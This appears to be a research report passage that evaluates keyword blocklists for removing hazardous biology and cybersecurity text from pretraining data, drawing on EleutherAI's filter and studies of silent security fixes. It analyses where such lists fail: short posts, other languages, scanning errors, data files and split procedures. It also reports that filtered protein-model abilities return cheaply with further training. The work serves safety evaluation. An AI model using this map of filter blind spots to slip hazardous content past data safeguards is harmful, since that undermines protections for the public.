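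The two methods also need different amounts of labelled data. A sample of 400 flagged commits is enough to roughly estimate the whole list's precision, but a term responsible for 1% of the matches would appear in only about four of them. Sampling therefore mostly helps to refine the common terms. EleutherAI could score thousands of terms because its papers already had labels, but the scores of rare terms are still unreliable. A term that appears in five papers, two of them targets, scores exactly 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.85. A term that appears in only one paper scores 1 if that paper is a target, and EleutherAI doesn't mention requiring a minimum number of papers per term.

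*Exploring Security Commits in Python* (2023) dealt with rare terms by setting a minimum frequency. It automatically extracted candidate terms from flaw descriptions and the messages of known fixes, then kept those that were frequent enough and correlated with security commits. The minimum removes terms that correlate only by chance, but it also removes unusual terms that may be the only clue to some fixes. Three experts checked the flagged commits. The unflagged commits, including any fixes without a listed term, became the dataset's examples of non-security changes.

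### The same threshold on a different mix of documents

Because precision depends on the base rate, a threshold that works on one collection may mean little on another. The relationship is:

precision = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Here π is the base rate (the share of documents that are targets), a is the share of target documents that contain the term, and b is the share of other documents that contain it.

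Of EleutherAI's 74,272 labelled papers, 15,231 were target papers, so π was 20.5%. A term unrelated to the hazardous topics would therefore score about 0.2. To score 0.4, a term has to be only about 2.6 times as common in target papers as in general biology papers.

Now suppose that 1% of the documents in a pretraining corpus are targets, and that the other 99% use the term as often as general biology papers do. Out of 100,000 documents, 1,000 would be targets. If the term appears in 2% of the other documents, it appears in about 5.2% of the targets, so it would match 52 targets and 1,980 other documents. Its precision would fall from 40% to about 2.5%.

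That assumption is too pessimistic for most specialist terms, because cooking blogs and football reports rarely mention cell cultures. The table shows what the same term's precision would be if other text used it less often than general biology papers do.

| Use of the term in other text, compared with general biology papers | Precision if 1% of documents are targets | Precision if 0.1% are targets |
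|---|---|---|
| As often | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| One-tenth as often | 21% | 2.5% |
| One-hundredth as often | 72% | 21% |

A highly technical term could be more precise on the open web than in the labelled papers, while a term with an everyday use could be far less precise. A builder can't tell which terms are which from the labelled papers alone, but can find out by counting each term's matches in a random sample of the real corpus and reading some of them.

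EleutherAI did not measure its filter's precision on the real corpus, but some of its published counts allow a rough estimate. On test documents derived from the WMDP collection, the blocklist as a whole had a precision of 58%. To train its classifier, EleutherAI also had Llama label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. The counts add up to 8,538 documents that Llama labelled as proxy knowledge and 66,327 that it did not, which puts precision at about 11%. That could be too high, since EleutherAI told Llama to count borderline cases as proxy knowledge. The estimate also assumes that the labelled documents were typical of those the blocklist flagged.

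The blocklist flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents to catch targets that, if the estimate is about right, made up around 1% of the corpus. Similarly, in one version of the filter, EleutherAI's classifier rechecked the flagged documents and removed only 0.94% of the corpus. The classifier had learned partly from Llama's labels, so this doesn't independently confirm the estimate. EleutherAI thought its filters probably had high false-positive rates, and its examples of filtered documents include a news report about oil prices during the pandemic.

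Precision also varies between software projects. Zhou and colleagues ran one keyword filter over four of them. In Linux it kept 7.4% of commits, and 69.4% of the labelled commits were security fixes. In the other three it kept 11% to 18%, and the share of fixes was much lower. Linux may have more security fixes, or its developers may use the listed words more consistently. A builder who had tuned the list on Linux would have greatly overestimated its precision on the other projects.

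### Limiting how much text the list removes

Some developers of training data choose blocklist terms by how much text each term would remove. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built the *WanJuan-CC* dataset from about 68 billion web documents. Their blocklist has 36,289 unsafe words, and they tried to leave out words that would delete too much. They called the result conservative and added classifiers for toxic and pornographic text to catch what it missed. The paper gives no figure for how much deletion was too much, so another developer couldn't apply the same test.

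*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether models behave worse after training on text about AI systems that turn against people. The test required a version of the training data with nearly all such text removed, so the researchers prioritized recall. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 portrayed AI or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with humans. They then wrote a blocklist by hand, aiming to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the documents for the main training stage and 7.88% of those for a later one.

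Their list has 685 terms in nine categories. Some terms flag a document on their own, including the names of fictional AI systems such as HAL 9000, AI companies, and technical terms such as "transformer" (a type of neural network, but also a piece of electrical equipment). Others count only in combination. For example, "robot" must appear in the same document as a word like "kills" or "dangerous", though the two can be pages apart. The filter removed a news article about military AI ethics that mentioned a robot for finding land mines. The researchers accepted such losses for an experiment but thought the method was probably unsuitable for production models.

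A removal limit is easy to check because a computer can count the flagged documents in a corpus without anyone labelling them. The share of documents removed also caps precision. If 1% of a corpus is hazardous and a list removes 9.3% of the corpus, at most about 11% of the removed documents can be hazardous, even if the list catches every hazardous one. A builder who also required a precision of 0.7 would have to remove less than 1.5% of the corpus, and would need much more selective terms or a classifier to avoid losing recall.

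## Why published recall figures can hide misses

Measuring a filter's recall requires a set of known targets, and how someone found those targets affects the result. If they found them by searching for the filter's keywords, measured recall will be 100% no matter how many other targets the filter misses. This selection bias is harder to notice when only part of the test set was found with those keywords, or when the test set came from another list with similar terms.

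### Test sets that keywords helped to choose

For *Devign* (2019), a program that looks for vulnerable functions in C code, the developers discarded every commit whose message matched none of their security keywords. Four security researchers labelled the remaining 48,687 commits and judged 23,355 of them (48%) to be vulnerability fixes. Running the same keywords over the labelled commits would therefore give a precision of 48% and a recall of 100%. The precision is a real finding, because it depends on how many commits the researchers judged to be fixes. But the recall would be 100% with any keyword list, even one containing only "injection", because any fixes that matched no keyword were discarded before the labelling.

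The Devign developers used keywords to collect training examples, not to measure the keywords' recall. The problem arises when someone later treats such a dataset as a fair sample of all fixes.

A dataset collected with a search pattern can leave out a large share of fixes. The security pattern in *Learning to Catch Security Patches* missed about 40% of known fixes. If the researchers had used that pattern to build their dataset, its measured recall would have been 100%.

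### Where EleutherAI's 98% comes from

EleutherAI tested its blocklist on two sets of documents. The first contained biology papers from the WMDP benchmark, rewritten versions of those papers, and some texts on other subjects. The second added documents from the web.

| | Without web documents | With web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |

EleutherAI called this recall near-perfect and took it as a sign that the blocklist was probably catching the vast majority of documents with proxy knowledge. According to the published numbers, the blocklist flagged every web target in the test, but the way EleutherAI chose those documents guaranteed this result. The slightly higher recall on web pages than on scientific papers is therefore weak evidence that the blocklist can handle the web's much greater variety.

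EleutherAI also published the number of documents of each kind, which makes it possible to work out how many the blocklist flagged.

| | Without web documents | With web documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 | 1,027 |
| Targets flagged | 9,588 | 10,615 | 1,027 |
| Targets missed | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Other documents | 12,884 | 19,521 | 6,637 |
| Other documents flagged | about 6,864 | about 13,499 | about 6,635 |

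The calculation has three steps:

1. A recall of 98.02% on 9,782 targets means 194 misses. A recall of 98.21% on 10,809 targets also means 194 misses. The 1,027 web targets therefore added none.
2. Dividing the flagged targets by precision gives the total number of flagged documents. In the first test this is 9,588 / 0.5828, or about 16,452, of which 6,864 were false alarms. In the second it is 10,615 / 0.4402, or about 24,114, of which 13,499 were false alarms.
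3. The web documents therefore added about 6,635 false alarms. There were 6,637 web documents that were not targets, and rounding in the published percentages easily explains the difference of two.

The blocklist flagged essentially all 7,664 added documents, whether or not they were targets, so a filter that flags everything would have done equally well.

This happened because EleutherAI drew the web documents from the roughly 75,000 that the blocklist had already flagged and Llama had labelled. That was a sensible way to train a classifier that reviews only flagged documents, but it left the blocklist's recall on web pages untested. Recall rose only because the test now included 1,027 documents that the blocklist was certain to flag. If EleutherAI had included all 8,538 web documents that Llama labelled as targets, recall would have risen to 98.9% with no change to the blocklist.

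The published accuracy figures are about a tenth of a percentage point lower than these counts imply. This could be because both tests left out about 80 of the non-target documents. That wouldn't change the conclusion, because the blocklist would still have correctly let through the same number of documents in both tests.

The web documents do provide evidence about precision, since Llama labelled about 11% of the 75,000 as targets. If that share holds for the whole pretraining corpus of about 410 million documents, the blocklist flagged about 3.9 million targets. Its recall then depends on how many targets are among the 375 million documents it let through:

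| Share of unflagged documents that are targets | Targets missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 38,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | about 3.8 million | 51% |

The last case seems unlikely for ordinary web text, but the published tests don't rule out any of the three. Someone would have to label a sample of unflagged documents to find out.

### What the 98% does show

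The test without web documents is more informative. Its targets were 2,444 papers that EleutherAI had not used to extract terms, plus 7,338 rewrites. It is therefore a fair test of whether the list catches papers similar to those its terms came from, and the list evidently does.

The papers are quite similar, though. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), they all come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and include the papers behind the benchmark's biology questions. They cover a few related topics in specialist vocabulary. A full-length virology paper could hardly avoid using two of the list's 6,178 terms.

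EleutherAI recognised that its labelled data was almost all scientific papers, while hazardous knowledge might also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. It therefore had a Llama model rewrite each target paper as an article, a lecture and an exam. But it told the model to keep all technical terminology in the articles and lectures, so those rewrites changed the style of the papers while keeping the words that the blocklist searches for. The exam instructions had no such rule, but they required questions about technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper, which would be hard to write without technical terms.

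EleutherAI does not report recall separately for each kind of document. Even if all 194 misses were exams, recall on exams would be about 92%. The test is therefore good evidence that the list works across different formats, but not that it works when the vocabulary changes.

The blocklist also flagged about 53% of the non-target documents in this test. Most of these were general biology papers and rewrites of them, and a smaller number covered subjects such as cybersecurity and law. A list broad enough to flag half of the non-target documents would unsurprisingly flag nearly every paper on the hazardous topics.

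The WMDP team used keywords to exclude hazardous topics from the general biology papers. This probably also removed many harmless papers that mention those topics, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. The blocklist's 58% precision may therefore be an overestimate, even for biology papers.

The exclusion could also hide misses. A paper with hazardous content but none of the keywords could have stayed in the general biology set, where it would count as harmless. If the blocklist let it through, the test would record a correct decision. EleutherAI notes that the WMDP team did not share its keyword list, so it is hard to check how often this happened.

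WMDP's cybersecurity texts would make a much worse test set for a blocklist. The WMDP team found the target passages by searching GitHub for phrases such as "fuzzing tutorial", "firmware extraction" and "data exfiltration". A language model then rated each passage for technical detail on hacking, and the team kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10. The harmless passages came from searches for phrases like "databases" and "web development". A blocklist made of the same hacking phrases would probably do very well on these passages, but that would be weak evidence of how well it catches hacking guides that use other words.

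EleutherAI says it did not measure its filters on the real training data because labelling so much text would be difficult. It argues that the filters' recall must be high enough because the filtered models did badly on WMDP's biology questions. One test used 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answer choices alone. The unfiltered model answered 43.2% correctly, and the model trained on data filtered only by the blocklist answered 34.7% correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. When the models could not compare the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance.

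This is better evidence than the test with web documents, because what a model knows depends on all the text that got through the filter. But the questions came from the same collection of papers as the blocklist's terms. The low scores suggest that little text on those subjects got through in a form the models could learn from. They are much weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge that the papers don't cover.

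### Detectors that do worse on unreported fixes

Software researchers have a similar problem with models trained to recognise vulnerability-fixing commits. They often train and test these detectors on fixes linked from the NVD. Irsan and colleagues tested how well such detectors work on unreported fixes.

They trained detectors on three collections of NVD-linked fixes. Two covered only Java, and the third had 31,883 fixes in 81 programming languages. They then tested each detector on other fixes from the same collection and on datasets meant to represent unreported fixes. These were the hand-checked fixes in Bui and colleagues' JavaVFC dataset, fixes from the C and C++ dataset PatchDB, and the part of Devign that covers the video program FFmpeg and the computer emulator QEMU.

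Irsan and colleagues compared the results by F1, a score that combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 was lower on the supposedly unreported fixes in all 18 of their main comparisons, by 6% to 90%. The table shows five of these comparisons, with the NVD-linked result first in each cell.

| Detector and training data | Unreported fixes from | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fall in F1 |
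|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Java | JavaVFC | 98.82% → 40.22% | 84.77% → 4.86% | 91.26% → 8.68% | 90% |
| GRAPE, Java | JavaVFC | 76.67% → 48.55% | 82.14% → 39.41% | 79.31% → 43.51% | 45% |
| CodeT5, 81 languages | JavaVFC | 63.15% → 28.30% | 71.33% → 88.17% | 67.00% → 42.85% | 36% |
| CodeBERT, C and C++ | Devign | 78.96% → 47.36% | 84.88% → 83.06% | 81.81% → 60.32% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, 81 languages | PatchDB | 73.48% → 52.31% | 53.03% → 64.86% | 61.60% → 57.91% | 6% |

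The most extreme result is in the first row, where CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code and its documentation, found about 85% of the NVD-linked fixes but fewer than 5% of those in JavaVFC.

But a lower F1 doesn't always mean more misses. Precision fell in all 18 comparisons, while recall fell in only ten and rose in the other eight. CodeT5, for example, lost 36% of its F1 on JavaVFC even though it found a larger share of the fixes. Someone mainly worried about misses should look at recall separately.

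Some of the fall in precision may come from the mix of commits in the tests. Irsan and colleagues say they tested the detectors trained on 81 languages on equal numbers of fixes and other commits. But CodeT5's results on JavaVFC are only possible with at least 2.2 other commits for every fix. A larger share of other commits lowers precision and can greatly lower F1. In *Devign*, the program's own F1 fell from 73% to 27% when its developers reduced the share of vulnerable functions in the test from about half to 10%. Recall doesn't depend on this mix, so it is the safer comparison here.

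Missing security words in commit messages can't explain CodeBERT's sharp drop in recall on JavaVFC, because that version of the detector read only code changes. When Irsan and colleagues also gave CodeBERT the messages, recall still fell from 92.89% to 11.04%.

Differences between projects probably explain part of the fall. In a smaller experiment, Irsan and colleagues trained and tested CodeBERT on the same 32 Java projects. Recall fell only from 64% to 59%, and F1 from 68% to 59%. In a similar experiment on C and C++ projects, F1 still fell sharply, from 90% to 60%.

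Irsan and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier to tell whether a commit message came from the NVD-linked collection or from JavaVFC. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the most useful words were "merge", "reported", "signed" and "cve", and about 15% of the NVD-linked commits gave a CVE number.

They conclude that reported and unreported fixes differ considerably. But the classifier could also have learned other differences between the two datasets. JavaVFC contains only Java projects, and all its messages matched Bui and colleagues' keywords, while the NVD-linked collection covers 81 languages and didn't require a match. The 84% therefore shows that the datasets are easy to tell apart, but not how much of the difference comes from reporting.

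The comparison of flaw types has a similar weakness, because Irsan and colleagues grouped the JavaVFC flaws into broad categories but left the NVD ones in narrower categories. They labelled 50 JavaVFC fixes and found that the most common type was improper control of a resource, at 30%. In the NVD-linked collection, the most common type was cross-site scripting (an attack that inserts malicious code into a web page), at 13.9%. The standard classification places memory-buffer errors, which are common in the NVD, within the broad category of resource control, so some of the apparent difference comes from the labels.

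### Results from older language models

Irsan and colleagues also tested seven language models on JavaVFC commits without training them for the task. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the highest F1, at 53.62%. GPT-4.1 found only 6.04% of the fixes, and o3-mini found 3.42%. The researchers concluded that the models were no better than random guessing, which had an F1 of 49.34%.

All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and four of them have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

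The prompt may also have lowered recall. The model had to answer whether it detected a security vulnerability in the code, not whether the commit fixed one. A model that correctly classified the new code as safe might reasonably answer "no".

The comparison with random guessing is also doubtful. Guessing would achieve an F1 of about 49% if there were equal numbers of fixes and other commits, but the paper's detailed counts for Llama-3.1-8B show 761 fixes and 3,805 other commits. With that mix, guessing "yes" half the time would give an F1 of about 25%, so Llama's 44.93% would be well above chance.

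### How selection affects the unreported fixes

Many of the fixes in JavaVFC and Devign may be unreported, but few, if any, have messages that give no hint of a security problem. Both datasets include only fixes whose messages matched a security keyword, although some of the keywords are broad. One JavaVFC message, for example, describes a "potential deadlock", in which two operations block each other indefinitely. A fix whose entire message was "Tidy header parsing" would be in neither dataset. Detectors could therefore do even worse on fixes with no such hint than they did in these tests.

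Also, some of the supposedly unreported fixes were reported. Irsan and colleagues found 15 commits in both JavaVFC and their NVD-linked collection. There may be more, since many NVD records don't link to the commit that fixed the flaw.

In *PatchDB*, Wang, Wang and colleagues started with about 4,000 NVD-linked fixes and searched 200,000 random commits for the closest match to each. They checked the matches and found that about 29% were security fixes, compared with 8% when they screened commits without such a search.

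This method doesn't require a keyword match, so it can find fixes whose commit messages contain none of the keywords. But it favours commits that resemble reported fixes, which may be why detectors missed fewer of the fixes it found. Recall rose in six of the eight main comparisons that used PatchDB, but in only two of the nine that used JavaVFC. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) also uses PatchDB, to compare language models with agents built on them, so its results depend on the same selection. The fixes found by screening random commits would be a better test of a keyword list's recall, because the researchers chose those commits without using keywords or resemblance to known fixes.

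Selection also makes it harder to evaluate the remedy that Irsan and colleagues propose, adding some JavaVFC fixes to the NVD-linked training data. They report that adding just 100 raised CodeBERT's F1 by 15%, but they measured the starting score of 44.27% on the full JavaVFC dataset and the later scores on a small part of it. That part appears to have contained 76 fixes, based on the recall figures. The table uses the original detector's score on this smaller test set instead of the 44.27%.

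| JavaVFC fixes added to training | Precision | Recall | Fixes found, out of 76 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00% | 63.16% | 48 | 55.81% |
| 100 | 82.35% | 36.84% | 28 | 50.91% |
| 300 | 72.22% | 51.32% | 39 | 60.00% |
| 500 | 70.77% | 60.53% | 46 | 65.25% |
| 627 | 74.70% | 81.58% | 62 | 77.99% |

On this test set, adding 100 fixes lowered F1 and raised the number of misses from 28 to 48. Adding 300 or 500 improved F1, even though the detector still missed more fixes than the original had. It found more fixes than the original only when Irsan and colleagues added all 627.

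Adding all 627 fixes produces a large gain, but the same keyword search found both the added fixes and the test fixes. A detector that reads commit messages could improve by learning the words on Bui and colleagues' list, which would not help it find fixes whose messages lack those words. For the same reason, JavaVFC is a poor test of whether detectors should read messages. Irsan and colleagues recommend reading them because messages raised CodeBERT's recall on JavaVFC from 4.86% to 11.04%, but a keyword search had already selected those messages.

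Some commits that the tests count as harmless may be silent security fixes. For each JavaVFC fix, Irsan and colleagues took five random commits from GitHub as examples of other changes. They expected few of these to be security fixes and considered the effect negligible. But if the 8% that Wang and colleagues found in C and C++ projects also applied here, about 300 of the 3,805 random commits would be security fixes, compared with 761 labelled ones. The tests would then count each of those 300 that a detector found as a false alarm, and each that it missed as a correct result.

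## Whether hazardous text escapes word lists the way silent fixes do

Long technical documents probably escape word lists less often than security fixes do, because it is hard to write several pages about a subject without naming it. Short posts, text in other languages and data files could escape much more often. No published study seems to have tested this directly, which would mean gathering hazardous documents without relying on their vocabulary, running a blocklist over them and counting the misses. The closest evidence comes from word lists meant to catch other kinds of text, such as toxic language, cybersecurity text and posts about COVID-19.

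### Which causes of silence carry over

A keyword search of code history usually scans only the commit message, which averaged 69 words in the projects that Zhou and colleagues studied. A training-data filter scans the whole document. EleutherAI's main training corpus had about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 410 million documents, an average of about 1,220 tokens, or roughly 900 words, per document. The filter therefore has about 13 times as much text in which to find a listed term.

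The two kinds of list also contain different kinds of words. Words like "vulnerability" and "exploit" express a judgement about a change, and a programmer who hasn't noticed the security problem has no reason to use them. EleutherAI's blocklist consists mostly of technical names for viruses, cells and laboratory methods, and a virologist has to name the virus even if she never thinks about weapons. A blocklist of alarming words such as "bioweapon" would work more like a security keyword list, and would miss many papers by researchers who had no reason to use such words.

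| Why a fix has no security wording | Closest equivalent in training data | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer did not recognise the flaw | The author did not think of the text as hazardous | Mostly not, if the list names technical subjects |
| The message is very short | Forum posts and other short texts | Probably |
| Only the code shows the problem | Data files with little or no prose | Probably |
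| The list was written for a different kind of flaw | Other languages, older terms and local names | Probably |
| The project has a secrecy rule | The author is avoiding moderators or filters | Possibly, but nobody knows how often |

The last column is inference, and the evidence behind it varies a lot from row to row.

*IntelliRadar* (2024) gives one of the few measurements of how well keywords filter technical prose. The system gathers reports about malicious software packages and uses keywords to discard irrelevant text. In a test on 250 relevant and 250 irrelevant texts, the keywords missed 9 of the relevant ones, for a recall of 96.4% (95% confidence interval about 93% to 98%). The two word lists that researchers tried on known security fixes missed about 10% and 40% of them. Reports about malicious packages are probably an easier case, though, because their authors want to warn people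 and have to name the dangerous package.

### Document length and the two-term rule

How many hazardous documents EleutherAI's two-term rule catches depends on how many listed terms they tend to contain. Suppose that number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the mean is λ, the probability of no listed terms is e<sup>−λ</sup> and the probability of exactly one is λe<sup>−λ</sup>. The filter misses the document in both cases, so:

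recall = 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 + λ)

If documents contain a mean of 6 listed terms, about 0.2% contain none and 1.5% contain one, so a filter that requires two terms has a recall of 98.3%. With a mean of 2, those shares rise to 13.5% and 27.1%, and recall falls to 59%. The next table also shows recall when the filter requires one term or three.

| Mean number of listed terms | Recall if one term is enough | Recall if two are needed | Recall if three are needed |
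|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 90.8% | 76.2% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 59.4% | 32.3% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 26.4% | 8.0% |

A stricter rule does little harm when documents are full of listed terms and a great deal when they are not.

Document lengths in real training data vary enough for this to matter. EleutherAI's second, smaller training stage combined web pages with several other sources, and the published totals give the average document length for each. The recall column below assumes that hazardous text from every source has one listed term per 250 tokens. That rate is invented, so the column shows only the effect of length.

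| Source | Average tokens per document | Expected listed terms | Recall under the two-term rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1,220 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Wikipedia | 596 | 2.4 | 69% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 569 | 2.3 | 66% |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 368 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Flan (instructions with answers) | 294 | 1.2 | 33% |

The real rate surely differs between sources. The academic entries are too short on average to be full papers, so many are probably abstracts. Abstracts contain many technical terms for their length, so recall on them could be far higher than 43%. A casual forum question may have fewer terms than assumed in the table.

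The Poisson model also treats every hazardous document as having the same expected number of terms. If half of them have a mean of 11 and the other half a mean of 1, the overall mean is still 6, but recall is 63% instead of 98.3%. The model also assumes that one term doesn't make another more likely, but a document that uses one technical term often uses several more, and may repeat the same one. If the filter counts only different terms, a page that repeats a single listed name ten times will still get through.

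EleutherAI's measured recall of 98% on papers and rewrites would correspond to a mean of just under 6 listed terms per document. The real average is unlikely to be that low, because a full virology paper probably contains dozens of listed terms. The misses more likely came from a minority of documents with unusually few terms. An average would hide these documents, so a builder would need the distribution of matches by document type to find out which ones a list will miss.

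### Short and informal posts

Like commit messages, forum posts contain few words for a filter to match, and their writers often assume that readers know the context. The evidence comes from software security, where *PUMiner* (2020) looked for security posts on question-and-answer sites for programmers. The longest published keyword list that its researchers knew of had 127 terms but lacked "ssh", the name of a common protocol for logging in to remote computers. They found that this one omission would cause a search to overlook 32,216 potential security posts. They don't seem to have confirmed that all of these concerned security, so the figure can't be turned into a recall rate, but it does show how many posts a search can miss because of a single gap when each post has only a few chances to match.

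*REST* (2020), which searched security forums, lists other reasons that keywords fail there. Users may not know all the relevant terms, words appear in many forms, and people on international forums make spelling mistakes and mix languages. A list written before a piece of malware existed can't include its name. The same should be true of a newly named virus strain or chemical, although documents about it may also contain older terms that are on the list.

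Informal posts about hazardous biology may escape word lists the way silent fixes do, but this is conjecture. Any forum posts in EleutherAI's tests were ones the blocklist had already flagged.

### What toxicity lists miss

Developers have used word lists against toxic and sexual text for longer than against hazardous science, and there is better evidence of what gets through. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every document containing any word from a public list of obscene terms. Yet *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful content, including hate speech, is common in web datasets such as C4. Any hateful page still in C4 must contain none of the listed words, unless the filter failed to run as described. This shows that harmful text can escape such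 a list, but not how often. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues also count as harmful some content, such as misinformation, that the list was not designed to catch.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists (one of slurs, one of sexual vocabulary) and two toxicity classifiers over sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They then gave 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged to three guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. One guardrail, MD-Judge, classed 2,948 of them (about 1.1%) as toxic or demeaning to a group. All three guardrails also flagged some advertisements for sexual services that the sexual-vocabulary list had missed, although the list was meant to catch sexual content.

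The 1.1% is a doubtful estimate of how much toxic text escapes. Two people who read a separate sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, so many of the 2,948 may be harmless. That sample was chosen to include many cases where the systems disagreed, so the 91.3% can't simply be applied to the rest. The classifiers also missed all 2,948, so the fault is not unique to word lists.

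The unflagged sentences appear to come from the same documents as the flagged ones, though the paper's description is muddled because it gives 72,659 as the number of both flagged sentences and source documents. If that reading is right, a developer who removed every document with a flagged sentence would have removed the 2,948 as well. A harmful sentence with no listed word often appears near others that have one, so a filter that checks whole documents can catch it, whereas a commit message rarely has surrounding text to check.

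Hazardous science probably escapes word lists less often than toxic text does. A laboratory procedure is hard to explain without technical terms, while people can insult or threaten someone in ordinary words. EleutherAI draws a related distinction, suggesting that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as toxicity without precise knowledge.

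Text that is unwanted for its theme is more like toxic text than scientific text, because it can convey that theme without telltale words. *Alignment Pretraining* tested its blocklist on labelled documents that came mainly from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from writing about AI safety. Those documents were unlikely to include a fable about a creation turning on its maker that used no science-fiction vocabulary, so perfect recall on them would not show that the list could catch such a fable.

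### Other languages and older text

An English word list will miss most text in other languages. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for 795 English terms, used to estimate how much security content there was in public collections of example prompts. The first passes failed to match the non-English prompts, so the cybersecurity model's developers left those prompts out of the analysis. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a developer filtering training data could do the same only by dropping other languages from the corpus altogether.

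EleutherAI's main corpus is in English, so its published results don't show how well an English blocklist would work on multilingual data. Some listed terms would still match, because scientists in many countries use the same Latin species names and English abbreviations, but how much this helps is unknown.

Translating the list only partly solves the problem. *Regular Expressions for Fast-response COVID-19 Text Classification* (2021) describes a multilingual filter whose developers started each new language with "corona" and "corona virus". They then took posts from groups known to discuss the virus and looked for words that were unusually common in the posts the filter had missed. In Russian this turned up Russian terms, but in Bengali and Punjabi the most common missing words were English. A filter that used only a careful Bengali translation of the English list would have missed those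 words too.

Published word lists cover some languages much better than others. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) searched the training data of Apertus, a Swiss open model, for harmful terms in English, Italian, French and German. One of its sources for those terms, the obscenity list used to filter C4, has entries in 28 languages, including Kabyle and Thai. A search like this counts how often the listed terms occur, so it can't find harmful text that doesn't contain them or that is in a language nobody searched.

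Old documents pose a different problem for word lists, because names for substances, diseases and procedures change, and a list extracted from recent papers will contain mostly recent names. Such a list could miss local names and slang for the same reason. Arnett and colleagues provide indirect evidence from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text in several languages, most of it from the 18th and 19th centuries. They found that a toxicity classifier built for modern web pages did very badly on this text, giving higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacting too strongly to words such as "fear" and "army". The evidence is only indirect because these errors are false alarms, not missed hazards, and they come from a classifier, not a word list.

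Many old texts also contain scanning errors. Suppose software misreads 2% of characters at random and the filter needs an exact match. A 12-character term then survives about 78% of the time. In the Poisson example, a mean of 6 listed terms falls to 4.7 readable ones, and recall drops from 98.3% to about 95%. A mean of 2 falls to about 1.6, and recall drops from 59% to 47%, so scanning errors would reduce recall more for documents that were already easy to miss.

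### Data files with no prose

A file of scientific data is the closest parallel to a fix that is visible only in the code. A protein sequence, for example, is a string of letters that each stand for an amino acid. A database may label it with the names of the protein and its source organism. A word list can flag the label but not the sequence, just as a search of commit messages can flag the message but not the code change.

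Such files may already be part of general training data. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) tested whether language models could predict the next amino acid when given the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could, even for protein families that no paper discusses, but not when Tu shuffled the sequences. They also succeeded on 56 proteins that became public only after their training data ended, so they had learned general patterns, though they may also have memorized individual sequences. Other companies' models showed no sign of this ability. Tu's test used bacterial proteins and does not show that the training data included anything hazardous. Anthropic may have chosen the sequences deliberately and left out any it considered risky.

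Filtering sequence data by where it came from can work even when a blocklist would find nothing to match. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences alone. The filtered models were worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but kept most of their ability on other proteins. The effect grew as the models increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

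However, further training on the removed viral families restored the lost performance, for about $80 in computing time even with the largest models. This is a weakness of filtering in general, not of how Maiwald and colleagues selected the files. It matters because some developers have cited data filtering to justify releasing their models' weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

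### Hazards spread over several documents

Some knowledge may be hazardous only in combination. Several documents could each contain a harmless part of a procedure, and a model trained on all of them might connect the parts. A blocklist checks each document separately, so it would have no basis for removing any of them. This is conjecture, and no study seems to have measured how often it happens in a pretraining corpus or how well models of different sizes can connect the parts.

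Finer filtering would not help when each piece of text looks harmless, because it only works on smaller pieces. The method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. The best available check is to test the trained model's knowledge, as EleutherAI did with biology questions.

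The token-level study also found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer uses enough computing power in training. That finding may not apply to word lists. If a classifier's mistakes are scattered, a model sees only a few passages on each subject. A word list is more likely to miss one language or one type of document almost entirely, and a model might learn a subject quite well from the text that gets through.

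### Vulnerability fixes in code training data

Research on silent fixes applies directly to commit histories used as training data. A developer who wants a model to know less about software vulnerabilities might try to remove security fixes from those histories by searching commit messages for keywords. Software researchers have used the same method to find fixes, and it misses any fix whose message contains none of the keywords. Of the two word lists that researchers tried on known Linux fixes, the broader would leave about a tenth of them in the data and the narrower more than a third, and either could also leave in unreported fixes.

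The fixes that the filter misses would still be informative, because a commit shows the vulnerable code next to its repair even if the message doesn't mention the vulnerability. The secrecy rules that protect users from attackers would make filtering harder for the developer, because they keep the words the filter relies on out of the message.

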